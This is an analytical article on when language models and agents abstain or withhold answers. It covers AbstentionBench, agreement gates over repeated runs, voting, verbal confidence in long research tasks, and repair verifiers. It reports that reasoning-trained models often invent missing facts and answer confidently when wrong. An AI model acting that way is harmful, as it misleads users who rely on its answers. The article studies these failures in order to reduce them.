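Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains or points out the problem.

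To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

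The models' written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. The problem may therefore be partly that models don't act on their doubt, since rewarding definite answers would encourage them to answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without greatly increasing needless abstentions.

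The 24% comes from two pairs of models, and the automatic judge of abstention agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Newer reasoning models can abstain often. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of questions, though o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, declined 3%. But all SimpleQA questions have answers, so declining them takes a different skill from noticing a missing fact.

High accuracy does not ensure that a model abstains when unsure, either. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on 86% of the questions it did not get right. Per 100 questions, that is about 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 abstentions. With 1 point per right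 answer and a penalty of 1 point per wrong one, it would score 20. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score −54, while a model that never answered would score 0.

Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience compares a model before and after reasoning training, so these scores cannot confirm or refute AbstentionBench's finding for the leading models of late 2026. They do show that a model can set an accuracy record while rarely abstaining.

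## Running an agent several times and acting only on agreement

The agreement gates described so far put the same question to a model several times. With an agent, each repeat is a complete run of the task, so the designer can compare the actions in each run as well as the final answers.

### Releasing an answer only when three runs match

Mehta tested this on 200 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. The agent usually answers after four or five steps. Each of four models attempted every question ten times. Mehta simulated a gate by drawing three of the ten runs and releasing the answer only if all three matched (an agreement score of 1.0).

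If three answers match, the agreed answer is the same as the first one. The gate therefore never improves an answer, and a single run is the right baseline. The table gives answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

| Model | Single run: right / wrong | Three runs match: right / wrong | Same number withheld at random: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 / 18.5 | 54.3 / 7.5 | 50.4 / 11.4 |
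| GPT-5 | 79.6 / 20.4 | 48.6 / 6.6 | 43.9 / 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 / 26.4 | 46.9 / 6.9 | 39.6 / 14.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 / 27.8 | 47.5 / 17.2 | 46.7 / 18.0 |

For the first three models, the gate released answers to 54–62% of questions, and 87–88% of those answers were right. With GPT-5, the gate cut wrong answers from 20.4 to 6.6 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell from 79.6 to 48.6. Withholding as many answers at random would have left 11.3 wrong, so only 4.7 of the 13.8 errors removed are due to the agreement score. Under the rule from the first section, this gate is worth using if a mistake does about 2.2 to 7.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Requiring five matching runs instead of three would leave 43.4 right and 4.7 wrong.

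The gate did almost nothing for Gemini. Its released answers were right 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a single run.

Differences in wording probably caused the gate to withhold many right answers. On 21% of the questions, no two of GPT-5's three answers matched. The published figures imply that an answer picked from these sets of three was right about 69% of the time. If the three answers had all differed in meaning, at most one could have been right, so a random pick would have been right at most a third of the time. The test for a match must therefore have been stricter than the test for a right answer, which accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. For Gemini, an answer picked from the sets with no match was right about 76% of the time, slightly more often than when all three runs matched. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy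 does, might have let more right answers through and made the gate more useful for Gemini.

Three matching runs are much stronger evidence from GPT-5 than from Gemini, but a developer could not know this without grading some answers. Mehta nevertheless presents unanimity as a rule that needs no calibration questions.

A developer also has to check that the runs can vary. At first, Gemini repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs despite a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. On such a service, the runs would almost always agree, so a gate would release nearly every action.

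Agreement predicted errors better than verbal confidence did. Mehta tested this on 100 of the questions, running each five times and having the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings.

### Comparing actions instead of answers

Mehta also counted how many different sequences of actions each model used in its ten runs. The average ranged from 2.3 for Claude to 4.2 for Llama. The models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more.

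Mehta did not build a gate on this measure, but the published counts show how one would perform. Suppose it released the most common of the ten answers whenever the runs used at most two sequences. Per 100 questions, the results would be:

| Model | At most two action sequences: right / wrong | Same number withheld at random: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5 / 10.0 | 64.7 / 12.8 |
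| GPT-5 | 61.5 / 9.0 | 56.8 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0 / 5.5 | 23.8 / 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0 / 9.0 | 43.7 / 17.3 |

Comparing actions works well for Gemini, where comparing answers failed, but adds little for Llama, where comparing answers worked best. A developer would need to test both comparisons on graded questions to find out which suits a given model.

Claude's errors are the hardest to catch by checking whether runs agree. When its most common answer was wrong, its ten runs had used at most two action sequences 61% of the time, so a gate on actions would let those errors through. The gate on three matching answers lets through about 41% of Claude's wrong answers. For Llama, the figures are 25% for the action gate and 26% for the answer gate.

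Mehta's explanation is that an early mistake commits the agent to a path. If it searches for the wrong person at the second step, everything it reads afterwards concerns the wrong person. When every run makes the same early mistake, they all reach the same wrong answer (see the later section on a medical case). On the hardest questions, however, about 30% of the consistent errors were correct answers that the string-matching grader rejected.

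Agreement on actions may also be an indirect measure of how hard a question is. Mehta estimated difficulty from how often all four models got each question right, then checked whether the number of action sequences still predicted accuracy after controlling for difficulty. It clearly did for Gemini (partial correlation −0.49) but not for Claude (0.01). A measure of difficulty can still help a gate withhold answers to hard questions, but running the agent ten times is a compute-intensive way to get one.

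Another weakness of comparing whole sequences is that once two runs diverge, the agent faces different situations, in which different actions may be sensible. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that such a comparison confuses differences in what the agent encountered with differences in how it decides. It proposes finding points where different runs were in the same state and comparing only the actions taken from there.

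Mehta's agent had three tools and short tasks, so these results may not carry over to more open-ended work. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software-engineering tasks, where runs averaged between 10 and 82 steps. The models ranked in the same order of consistency, but Mehta had success rates for only ten of the tasks, so this test does not show whether agreement predicts success in coding.

### Why voting corrected so few errors

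When runs disagree, a system can return the most common answer instead of withholding one. In Mehta's experiment, a vote over three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama and by less than 1 point for the other models. With ten runs, the gain was 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, but Gemini's accuracy fell by 0.4.

A simple model shows when voting helps. Suppose each run is right with probability p, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer. The majority of three runs is then right with probability

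3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.7, a vote is right 78.4% of the time, a gain of 8.4 points. If p is 0.3, it is right 21.6% of the time, a loss of 8.4 points. Voting changes nothing if p is 0 or 1, so a model that gets most questions either always right or always wrong gains very little from it. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. It lowered accuracy on 57% of the individual problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

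Other agents gain much more from voting than Mehta's did. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, took votes over 16 runs of agents that search for information. On seven question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, voting raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5% to 42.6%, and that of a fine-tuned version from 38.8% to 47.2%. On three sets of longer search tasks, average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 75.5%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a run that produced no answer counted as wrong on its own but was left out of the vote.

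In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that voting over eight runs raised scores by about 5 to 10 points on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. With GLM-4.7-Flash, at least one of the eight runs was right on 59% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 33%. Voting also requires a single short answer from each run, so it cannot combine eight long reports.

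Mehta's small gains therefore apply to capable models on short searches through ten supplied paragraphs. Longer searches give each run more chances to fail differently from the others, and a vote can correct failures that most runs don't share.

Mehta concludes that agreement works better as a filter than as a way to choose an answer, because filtering raised accuracy by 6–14 points for three models. But that accuracy was measured only on the answers the filter released. With GPT-5, voting over three runs gives 80.1 right and 19.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the filter gives 48.6 right and 6.6 wrong. The filter is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

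### Agents that act on a customer's account

An agent that rebooks a flight may have no final answer to compare. Its closing message reports what it did, but success depends on whether it changed the right booking. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several ways to predict success in such tasks. They used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, and customer-service tasks from τ²-bench for an airline (50 tasks), a telecoms company (114) and a shop (114). A language model played the customer.

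Each of five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, did every task once at temperature 0. The benchmark graded this run as a success or a failure. The model then did the task three more times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers measured how far these runs agreed with the graded one. Two agreement scores did best overall:

- **Trajectory equivalence rate** is the share of the extra runs that reached the same outcome as the graded run. A separate language model reads both transcripts and decides, without seeing the grade or the customer's hidden instructions. With three extra runs, the score is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
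- **Action-set consistency** compares which types of action the runs used. For the set S of action types in the graded run and the set S′ in another, it is |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|, averaged over the extra runs.

Suppose one run messages the customer, looks up the booking and cancels it, while another messages the customer, looks up the booking and changes the date. They share two of four action types, so the action-set consistency is 0.5. This score ignores the details of each action, so two runs that cancel different bookings can still score 1. The equivalence judge is meant to detect such differences. When Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database, 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

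They compared agreement with token probabilities and with self-assessment. They used token probabilities to calculate a confidence score for each action, then combined the scores over the run, for instance by taking the mean or minimum. For self-assessment, the model read its own transcript and judged whether it had succeeded, either by stating a confidence or through P(True). The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models for one score of each type.

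| Tasks | Action-set consistency | P(True) | Token probability, mean over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Airline | 0.22–0.82 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.30–0.52 |
| Telecoms | 0.38–0.85 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.36–0.73 |
| Shop | 0.64–0.74 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.32–0.64 |

Self-assessment did best on BFCL-v4, where it beat agreement and needed only one extra call. It did poorly on the airline tasks, where the equivalence rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.87. On those tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 compared with 0.43). With so few tasks, the other differences could be due to chance.

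Token probabilities were the least reliable. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and dataset in the main results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, although only 21 were low enough to rule out chance. The rule for combining scores across actions could reverse the result. On the telecoms tasks, one score for Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers averaged it over all actions and 0.23 when they used only the first action. A gate with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to withhold successes and release failures.

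Agreement can also predict success worse than chance (an AUROC below 0.5). On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and its equivalence rate had an AUROC of 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison of individual runs helps to explain this, because it shows that failed runs often fail in the same way. Across the three customer-service datasets, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs in which both failed, and 22% of pairs in which only one succeeded.

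Suppose each extra run succeeds with the same probability q on every task. A successful run then has an expected equivalence rate of 0.95q + 0.22(1 − q), and a failed run has 0.22q + 0.40(1 − q). These rates are equal when q is about 0.2. Below that, a successful run is expected to match other runs less often than a failed run does, so agreement points to failure. The 0.2 boundary is not strict because real tasks differ in difficulty, and successes cluster on the easier ones, which makes agreement a better sign of success. Still, developers should be wary of acting only on agreement when an agent rarely succeeds.

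Counting the steps in a single run is an alternative to measuring agreement that needs no extra runs. On the airline tasks, failed runs tended to be longer, and a score that rated runs with fewer tool calls as more reliable had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77. It beat the best agreement score for three of the five models. On the shop tasks it was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.38 for MiniMax-M3. Anyone who proposes an agreement gate for agents should compare it with step counting.

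Bouchard and Chauhan calculated every score after the run had ended and did not test whether acting on the scores would help. The next section covers signals that are available earlier. In their simulation, a failed run does no harm. In a real airline system, the first run would change the booking before it could be compared with the others, and three more runs might change it again. A developer would have to run the agent on a copy of the system and carry out the actions on the real one only if the runs agreed.

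### Finding an error and repairing it

A system that detects disagreement can also try to repair the answer, for example by sampling again or asking a larger model. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) distinguishes repair from two other uses of a confidence score, ranking answers and withholding doubtful ones. A score that ranks answers very well can still be useless for repair, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one.

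If a gate replaces some answers, the change in accuracy is the share of answers it repairs minus the share it spoils:

Δ = P(replaced, first answer wrong, new answer right) − P(replaced, first answer right, new answer wrong).

Sethi calls wrong answers that get fixed recoveries and right answers that get spoiled harms. Suppose the gate replaces 20 of 100 answers, 12 of them wrong and 8 right. If the replacements fix 3 of the wrong answers and spoil 1 of the right ones, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. The system should make the 20 replacements only if that gain is worth more than the extra computation. If the gate had withheld the 20 answers instead, it would have removed 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones.

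Sethi tested a repair method with Qwen2.5-3B in MiniHouse, a small text environment in which an agent moves around a house and handles objects. At each step, a verifier posed the same request in three other wordings. If fewer than half of the replies repeated the proposed action, the system replaced it with a newly sampled one. Average agreement over a run ranked successful runs above failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But the agent succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with or without the verifier. In a larger test with three repetitions, both versions succeeded in the same 33 of 90 runs, and the version with the verifier used 4.32 times as many model calls.

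The same score might have been very useful for deciding which results to withhold. Its AUROC was 0.990, so a threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes could have released most of the 11 successes and hardly any of the 19 failures. Sethi did not fit such a threshold or test one on new tasks.

The verifier repaired nothing. Its replacements may have been no better than the original actions, or it may have made hardly any. Sethi did not record how often the gate fired in this test, so we cannot tell which from the results.

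A second test, with the larger model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did record the firing rate. On 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, none of the three systems with a verifier replaced any answers, yet their accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.3% for the plain model. The difference came from one problem, on which the model gave different answers to identical requests at temperature 0. Each system had made its own first request, so the apparent improvement was noise. Without the firing rate, a reader could have taken the result as weak evidence for verification.

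The test also had too few errors to show an improvement. The plain model got only four of the 60 problems wrong, so a gate could repair four at most. The usual test for paired results looks only at the problems whose outcome changed. If d outcomes change and all of them improve, the probability of a result at least this one-sided by luck is

2 × (1/2)^d.

The p-value is 0.125 for four improvements and 0.031 for six, the smallest number of improvements that brings it below the conventional limit of 0.05. Even a perfect repair system would not have reached significance. Sethi calculates that a test would need 157 problems to detect a true improvement of 5 percentage points four times out of five.

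Sethi recommends that researchers report the number of initial errors and the share of decisions on which the gate fired. Both checks are easy to apply to other studies. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 gave about 41 wrong answers to the 200 questions and the gate withheld 45% of its answers, so neither a shortage of errors nor an inactive gate explains the results. Bouchard and Chauhan's figure of 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini is much less certain, because it is based on only 12 successful runs.

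Strong models now solve most of the problems in many older benchmarks, so a shortage of errors will become more common in tests of both withholding and repair. In a separate check on the 60 saved GSM8K answers, Sethi drew three new answers to each problem and measured how many matched the original. All three matched on 58 problems. The published AUROC of 0.75 implies that the original answers to the other two problems were both wrong, so a gate requiring full agreement would have withheld two of the four errors and no right answers. Replacing those two answers repaired one of them. The remaining two errors were repeated in every sample. These results are good for the gate, but they rest on only four errors, and the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.5 to 1.

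With so few samples, many answers also have equal scores, and how a program orders them can affect the result. In one of Sethi's tests, the 30 of 50 answers with the most agreement appeared to be 100% accurate. But the cut-off fell among eight answers with the same score, which a real gate would have to release or withhold together. Depending on which of the eight the program kept, the accuracy could have been anywhere from 96.7% to 100%.

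DeepSeek made eight errors on the 60 MiniHouse tasks, so a significant result was possible there. The systems with a verifier replaced only 1.3% to 4.3% of the proposed actions and together recovered three tasks. Systems that sampled several actions and took the most common one recovered those three and two more. The best of these voting systems gained four tasks and lost none, using 2.23 times as many calls. Sethi reports a confidence interval for this gain that excludes zero, but four improvements are not significant by the paired test above.

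These experiments do not show whether a verifier that intervened more often would correct more errors or replace more right answers with wrong ones. They also do not test a better source of replacement answers, such as a stronger model or a person, which could make the same warning much more useful. Sethi suggests comparing the verifier with plain voting, using the same number of calls, on hundreds of problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

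## Confidence during long research tasks

The agreement scores in the previous section require several finished runs. A research agent may search the web for dozens of steps before it answers, so detecting a failing run halfway could save much of the computation. The obvious signal is verbal confidence, which an agent can state at every step of a single run. Two studies from 2026 tested it. One recommends having the agent reconsider as soon as its confidence drops, while the other recommends letting it finish and restarting the task if its final confidence is low.

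### Turning many scores into one

A run of twenty steps produces twenty confidence scores, but the decision to answer, flag doubt or abstain requires a single score. This can be the product of the twenty scores, their average, the lowest or the latest.

If every step of an agent's run has to succeed and the steps are independent, the run's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.95 would then all succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. But the steps are not independent, because each builds on earlier ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, for a product of 0.25. The true probability that both succeed is 0.5 if both need the same coin to land heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. A score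 of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)].

If each of twenty steps has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed could be anything from 0, if exactly one step fails in every run, to 0.95, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, so failures are positively correlated and the product of the steps' individual chances is too low. Lin and colleagues found this in the simulated household ALFWorld, where the product understated reliability for both models they tested once runs were longer than a few steps. Multiplying each step's chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded gives the exact figure, but an agent's stated confidence may not equal that chance.

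Multiplying the steps' confidence scores also treats one failed step as fatal, although a search agent can drop a bad query and try another. The product shrinks as a run gets longer, as it did in Matsnev's experiment. An average can hide a single fatal step, the minimum penalises a run for a doubt that the agent later resolved, and the latest score is useful only if the model has taken the earlier steps into account.

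### Reconsidering when confidence drops

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built a gate that acts at every step:

1. The agent proposes an action, states a confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts.
2. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the program carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the model rereads its explanation and makes three new proposals, each with its own confidence. It can revise each proposal up to three times.
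4. The program adds up the confidence behind each distinct action and carries out the one with the highest total.
5. The confidence and explanation stay in the agent's memory, where they can make later steps more cautious.

If one proposal is to open the first drawer, with confidence 0.9, and two are to open the second, with confidences 0.6 and 0.5, the agent opens the second. The default threshold is 0.85, chosen from four values between 0.80 and 0.95.

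The researchers tested the method on 140 tasks in ALFWorld and 140 in the simulated online shop WebShop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| Double-checks every step | 66.4 | 33.4 |
| Votes over six proposals at every step | 69.5 | 37.1 |
| Keeps its doubts in memory, never reconsiders | 65.7 | 31.4 |
| Reconsiders, but does not keep its doubts | 72.9 | 38.6 |
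| Full method | 74.3 | 42.9 |

(The text gives 42.5% for the full method on WebShop, but that is not a whole number of tasks out of 140.) Most of the gain comes from reconsidering. On ALFWorld, the full method completed 20 tasks that the plain agent failed and failed 5 that the plain agent completed. This is a real repair by Sethi's proposed measure, recoveries minus harms, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 250 experiments. In one of the failures, the agent had correctly found a pen but began to suspect it was a pencil and searched elsewhere until it ran out of steps.

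The experiment does not show that low confidence picked out the right steps to reconsider, because it did not include an agent that reconsidered equally often at random steps. When the threshold was raised from 0.85 to 0.90, the share of steps the agent reconsidered rose from 36% to 77%, so the higher threshold was hardly selective. Reconsidering can also do harm by raising the agent's confidence in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, a pattern they call "delusional confirmation".

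They also applied the method to research reports, with a threshold of 0.95. Here the gate checked the research plan before the agent began searching. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the quality score rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100. This is weak evidence, because the gain is small and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge.

### Confidence halfway through and at the end

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured when confidence starts to predict the outcome. They tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on 646 questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, using a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. Runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark.

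The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call, and the researchers computed four other signals from token probabilities. At the final step, verbal confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At the halfway point, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than verbal confidence alone. Kimi K2.6 had the best halfway AUROC, 0.67.

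Zhang and colleagues' results also favour the last step. The table compares AUROC for three ways of combining a run's scores. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are for the plain agent.

| Score used | ALFWorld | WebShop | Research questions, mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Lowest | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

(The 0.84 differs from the headline 0.85 probably because it includes runs of fewer than 11 steps, which the analysis of progress leaves out.)

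Li and colleagues also report how well fixed cut-offs detect failure. On average, about 62 of every 100 runs failed. Their precision and recall figures imply roughly the following results per 100 runs:

| When the gate checks | Cut-off | Failed / successful runs flagged | Same number flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 38 / 18 | 35 / 21 |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 60 / 33 | 58 / 35 |
| At the end | 0.8 | 29 / 2 | 19 / 11 |
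| At the end | 0.9 | 47 / 6 | 33 / 20 |

Halfway through a run, the gate is barely better than chance. Stopping every run below 0.8 at that point would save about 28% of all steps, assuming the flagged runs were of average length, but would lose almost half of the successes. A live gate also could not be timed to the halfway point, because that depends on when the run ends.

The gate at the end is much better, but it still lets many errors through. With a cut-off of 0.9, it would release about 32 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so about a third would be wrong. The models were overconfident throughout. At the halfway point, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded.

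Signs of trouble in an unfinished run, such as repeated failed searches, may be a better early signal than the model's own confidence. In a small test, a second model, GLM-5.1, looked for such signs in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. At the halfway point, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's assessments.

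### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Their example is a question about a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s (Francis L. Bartels).

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
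| 2 | Reworded that search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Combined the Nobel Prize and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

The first two scores come from a search that the agent soon dropped, so they have little bearing on the final answer. The search that produced the lead had the lowest score. For this successful run, the product of the scores is 0.11, the lowest is 0.55, the average is 0.74 and the last is 0.95. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would have interrupted each of the first four steps.

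To count switches, the researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs and an average of 8.5 per run. Hard questions could explain the pattern by causing both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often the model got them right. In every group, confidence predicted the outcome much better five steps after the last switch than just before it. On the hardest questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74.

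This evidence does not separate the effect of switching from the effect of being nearer the end. Five steps after the last switch, the agent has also read more pages and may have found an answer to check. Switching was much rarer on Humanity's Last Exam, where the researchers detected it in only 37% of runs, but GLM-4.7's confidence before the end was still a poor guide. Path switching is probably part of the explanation, but the agent having more information may matter as much.

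The wording of the confidence question could be another cause. In the main experiment, the model rated whether its next step would find relevant information, not whether its final answer would be right. But in two other versions tested with Qwen3.5-122B, which asked about the final answer, confidence was again weak early on and rose sharply at the end.

### Restarting after a low-confidence finish

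If confidence becomes useful only at the end, a system can let the agent finish and then decide whether to try again. In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent states its confidence with its final answer. If this is below a threshold, the agent starts again, up to ten attempts in total. In one version, the prompt includes the earlier answers and an instruction to give a different one. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest stated confidence.

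The threshold, chosen on separate validation questions, is the lowest value at which the answers above it are more accurate than the average answer by a set percentage. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b: BrowseComp / BrowseComp-zh | DeepSeek-V3.1: BrowseComp / BrowseComp-zh |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 / 38.0 | 29.5 / 51.1 |
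| Majority vote over ten | 47.5 / 50.5 | 36.7 / 59.9 |
| Restart from scratch | 52.1 (3.8) / 51.6 (2.3) | 41.3 (5.7) / 59.2 (3.4) |
| Restart, asking for a different answer | 54.5 (3.9) / 54.0 (2.4) | 41.8 (5.7) / 54.3 (3.7) |

Restarting matched or beat the vote in most cases with far fewer attempts. The exception is DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, where asking for a different answer did clearly worse than starting from scratch, possibly because it steers the model away from a right answer that it first gave with low confidence.

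Li and colleagues compared this last version with the method of Zhang and colleagues, using two models on all three benchmarks. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. They therefore recommend restarting after a low-confidence finish instead of intervening midway.

The two methods differ in more than timing, though. A restart gives the agent a completely new attempt, which is valuable in itself. With ten attempts at each BrowseComp question, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once for 70% of the questions. Reconsidering a single step offers much less variety. The midway method also ran with a threshold of 0.8, lower than the default of 0.85 and the 0.95 that its designers used for research. To isolate timing, an experiment would have to restart some runs at the first sign of low confidence and others only after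 they finished.

Neither method abstains. A more cautious system could withhold an answer when every attempt ends below the threshold. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, almost no answers with a confidence below 70% were right, so withholding those would lose very few correct answers. But even at a confidence of 90–94%, neither model was right more than 53% of the time.

### Verbal confidence compared with agreement

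For two of their models, Li and colleagues also used the eight runs per question to measure agreement among the final answers. On web searches, verbal confidence from a single run was a better signal than this agreement. Its AUROC on BrowseComp was 0.90 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.92 for GLM-4.7, while discrete semantic entropy over the eight runs had 0.84 for both. Verbal confidence also did better on the Chinese questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, semantic entropy did better, with 0.78 and 0.82 compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for verbal confidence.

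Mehta found the opposite on HotpotQA, where agreement was the better signal and verbal confidence was near chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 or below. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference. With about 20 errors in 100 questions, it could move an AUROC by roughly 0.14 in either direction, not enough to turn 0.55 into 0.85.

The most plausible reason for the difference is the tasks themselves. A BrowseComp question contains several clues that the answer must fit, so an agent that has not found a match has good reason to doubt its answer. A HotpotQA agent that follows the wrong person can still reach a neat answer after a few steps, without any sign of a mistake in the run. The advantage of verbal confidence disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam, which fits this explanation because its questions often depend on expert reasoning that a web search cannot confirm. Some of the high scores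 on long tasks may also come from runs that hit the step limit without an answer, which are easy to recognise as failures.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) also found little evidence within a single HotpotQA run of whether its answer was right. Classifiers that read the model's internal state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.56. The paper's explanation is that the result depends largely on the question, since the agent answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 in none. That cannot be the whole reason, because a good confidence score could still separate easy questions from hard ones.

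Mehta also tested none of the models in the study by Li and colleagues. Size alone probably matters little, since the five models in that study ranged from 27 billion to a trillion parameters but had similar final scores, from 0.82 to 0.88. But training could affect how a model reports confidence, and only a test of the same models on both kinds of task would settle this.

Both studies asked for confidence at the end of a run, so the timing of the question explains less than it might seem to. Mehta asked in a separate call after the agent had finished. When Li and colleagues tried separate calls with Qwen3.5-122B, confidence still became much more informative at the end. A separate call could do worse if the model sees only its answer and not the searches behind it.

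### Gates on shorter tasks and lasting actions

The results on research tasks provide little direct evidence about short tasks, because the analysis of progress excluded runs of fewer than 11 steps. The final result of a short task is not necessarily easier to predict early. In Mehta's experiment, agreement among the runs' actions at the second step predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

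The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Li and colleagues also tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Verbal confidence halfway through these tasks had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, well above the average for research tasks. Commands change files, so early choices constrain later ones, and the agents switched paths less often than on BrowseComp. A confidence check halfway through is more promising for command-line tasks than for research, though the sample of tasks is small.

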